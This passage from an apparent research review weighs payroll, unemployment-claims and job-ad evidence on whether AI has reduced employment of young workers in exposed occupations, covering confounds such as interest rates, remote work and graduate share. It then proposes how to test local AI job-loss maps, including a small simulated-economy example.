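*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence since ChatGPT, using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at clients of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

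Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and the declines were in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an assistant. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, the Dallas Fed economists Atkinson and Yamco also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among young workers.

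The main objection is that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern after extending the unemployment records to October 2025. The rise closely followed interest rates. Exposure after ChatGPT explained almost nothing further once the analysis allowed for exposed occupations reacting more strongly to interest rates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites another study that found the same early turn in job ads.

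Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changes their estimate very little:

| Control | Employment of ages 22–25, most compared with least exposed fifth of occupations |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
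| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The two sides partly measure different things. A graduate whom nobody hires usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so a hiring freeze for beginners could be severe and still barely appear in the claims data. But the critics also looked at 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gaps began to open before ChatGPT was released.

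The most important control for local maps is the share of graduates. Controlling for it halves the estimate, and in a second sample of firms shrinks it by more than two-thirds, from −19.3 to −5.9 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may work through education, because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education removes some of AI's real effect. But the true cause matters less to a forecaster choosing between exposure scores and graduate shares, because graduate shares also predict much of what exposure seems to predict about young workers.

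Even a real 19% gap would be hard to see in a metro's total employment, because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

### Remote work and other software

Jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on AI exposure and on remote work. AI and remote work arrived within a few years of each other, and both could reduce hiring of beginners. AI might do beginners' tasks, while remote work makes them harder to supervise and train.

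The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The table shows how much further the junior share of new hires fell, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure. It compares occupations within states.

| | Each measure alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

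Remote work and AI exposure look about equally harmful when their effects are estimated separately. When they are estimated together, remote work keeps most of its effect, while AI exposure loses more than two-thirds. Lambert and Schindler also compared firms with similar exposure to both. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted away from junior workers by about one percentage point more than firms that hadn't. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for AI use because they lacked equally good data on which firms used it.

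The payroll estimates hold up much better, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees up to mid-2026. Both explanations may also be right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate tasks, which AI could then take over.

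British data show the same overlap. Henseke and colleagues analyzed online job ads by occupation, local district and quarter. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, new ads fell by 8.4% more for every extra 30 percentile points of exposure. But exposure correlates at 0.82 with how many people in an occupation work from home, and the negative link disappeared once the researchers controlled for remote work. Exposure ratings from seven of their nine AI models then gave significant positive estimates, and the other two gave small negative ones.

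Exposure scores also reflect workers' use of other software. About a third of the link between exposure and British workers' reported use of AI disappears after accounting for the other technology they use at work.

A local map could therefore predict outcomes correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a map based on AI exposure might correctly pick the metros where junior hiring fell most between 2022 and 2025, even though remote work caused the decline. If employers then brought everyone back to the office, the map could fail even as AI kept improving. Tests of the map should therefore include the share of jobs that people can do from home as another baseline.

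### Results by place

Very little of this evidence tests predictions about places. Lambert and Schindler use data by state, and Henseke and colleagues use data by local district, but both studies compare occupations. To compare them fairly, they remove whatever happened to a whole state or region in a given period. That is good practice for their question, but it also removes the regional differences that a map of job forecasts is meant to predict.

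*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, divides US employment by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. This supports the payroll findings with government records, but the 12% is an average over many states, so it doesn't test a projection for any one of them. Some of the trends also shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

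The 2026 study of unemployment claims examines every state. In a few, including Alaska, California and Washington, unemployment risk in computer occupations rose after ChatGPT's release, so AI might have contributed there. People using an exposure map would look at California and Washington, but Alaska is a less obvious candidate because it has no large technology industry. Equitable Growth reports that California's own claims tracker also found rising claims among highly exposed workers in San Francisco and in the technology sector, though the tracker's creators warn that other economic changes could explain the increase.

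The older unemployment study comes closest to a direct test across places. Frank, Ahn and Moro combined all the scores into state averages and used them to explain each state's total unemployment rate. The scores increased the explained variation by 16.8% over the study's baseline, though no single score added much. The data end before generative AI.

#### Known geography and real change

Hiring Lab explains that its metro scores reflect job composition by design, so they would closely match incomes, education or the number of technology firms. Because those facts were known beforehand, matching them does not show that the scores can predict outcomes.

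A test of local job forecasts has to use changes in employment rather than levels. Correcting for a mountain town's height improves an estimate of its temperature but adds nothing to a forecast of how much it will warm. Similarly, knowing that San Jose has many programmers helps predict its job growth only if programmers' employment changes differently from everyone else's and the forecaster knows in which direction.

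An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't by itself show whether it will grow or shrink. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* combined exposure measures with the official projections for 2023–33. Jobs for highly exposed accountants, engineers and security analysts are projected to increase, while those for payroll clerks and data-entry workers are projected to decline.

### How to run a proper trial

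Nobody appears to have published a full trial of a local AI job map, in which researchers save the projection and later score it against simple baselines. Digital Planet's index is a good candidate for one because it covers the whole country and has a time limit, so researchers could score it in 2028 and again in 2031.

Local projections need to be saved now so that they can be tested later. The Cleveland Fed's researchers had to ask state offices for 16 of their 36 sets of old projections, and found 14 more only in the Internet Archive. Some states had kept nothing. The saved copy should include the area boundaries, occupation codes and baseline forecasts, along with the data source and error measure for the final comparison, so that the publisher can't later choose the outcome that makes the projection look best.

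The index projects job losses relative to what local employment would have been without AI, so the trial also needs a forecast of that employment. Suppose San Jose is forecast to grow by 4% without AI. Applying the index's projected loss of 9.9% gives 1.04 × 0.901 = 0.937, a fall of 6.3%. The baseline uses the national loss of 6.2% instead and predicts a fall of 2.4%. If employment actually falls by 5%, the local projection is off by 1.3 percentage points and the baseline by 2.6, which gives an added value of 0.5.

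The projection for one metro could be right by luck, so the test should cover all 530 areas, though areas with similar industries aren't independent tests. Researchers should also subtract the national average from every projection and outcome and compare the results. This would show whether the index put the losses in the right places even if its national figure was wrong.

Tests of local projections should measure more than total employment. In Nebraska, the employment share and unemployment risk of computer occupations rose together between 2010 and 2019, with a correlation of 0.86, so an occupation can grow while more people in it lose their jobs. The evidence since ChatGPT's release also suggests measuring hires of people in their early twenties, where an effect should appear first.

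### A test in a simulated economy

A perfect-model test could be run before 2028. Researchers would build a simulated economy with many metros, occupations and firms, then run it once with AI and once without. The difference between the runs would be AI's true effect on each simulated metro, which real data can never show directly. Researchers would then give a forecaster only the kinds of data available in real life, such as the national job loss, local job counts and exposure scores, and compare the forecaster's local estimates with the true effects.

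In a very small version of this simulation, three metros of equal size have exposures of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each loses a share of its jobs equal to one-fifth of its exposure multiplied by its adoption rate. The forecaster knows the national loss is 4% and divides it among the metros in proportion to their exposure.

| Exposure | Forecast loss | True loss if adoption is 50% everywhere | True loss if adoption is 75%, 50% and 35% |
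|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 3.5% |

If adoption is equal, the forecast is perfect and its added value is 1. With unequal adoption, its average error is 1 point, compared with a third of a point for a forecast of 4% everywhere, so its added value is (1/3 − 1) / (1/3) = −2. The forecaster has the same information in both cases and so can't tell which one applies.

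A serious test would add migration, local spending, firms with several offices and errors in the scores one at a time, to see which reduces the projections' accuracy the most. It could also fit the rule to an early period with weak AI and test it on a later one with strong AI, as climate scientists test their rules on a warmer century.

Lambert and Schindler ran a smaller, related test. They simulated data in which AI caused the whole fall in junior hiring and remote work caused none, then added noise to the AI exposure scores. Even when the noise was as large as the signal, their method wrongly attributed the fall to remote work in fewer than 5% of runs. Random error in the scores is therefore unlikely to explain their result, but the test doesn't rule out systematic error, such as scores that measure exposure to the wrong kind of AI.

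It is hard to build a model economy realistic enough to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that most economic models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted to it. These models leave out the months or years in which people are unemployed or have the wrong skills, which is the period that a forecast for the next two to five years mostly covers. A good result in such a model would therefore be weak evidence that a map works, but a bad result would be a strong reason to doubt it, because the real economy has the same complications and more.
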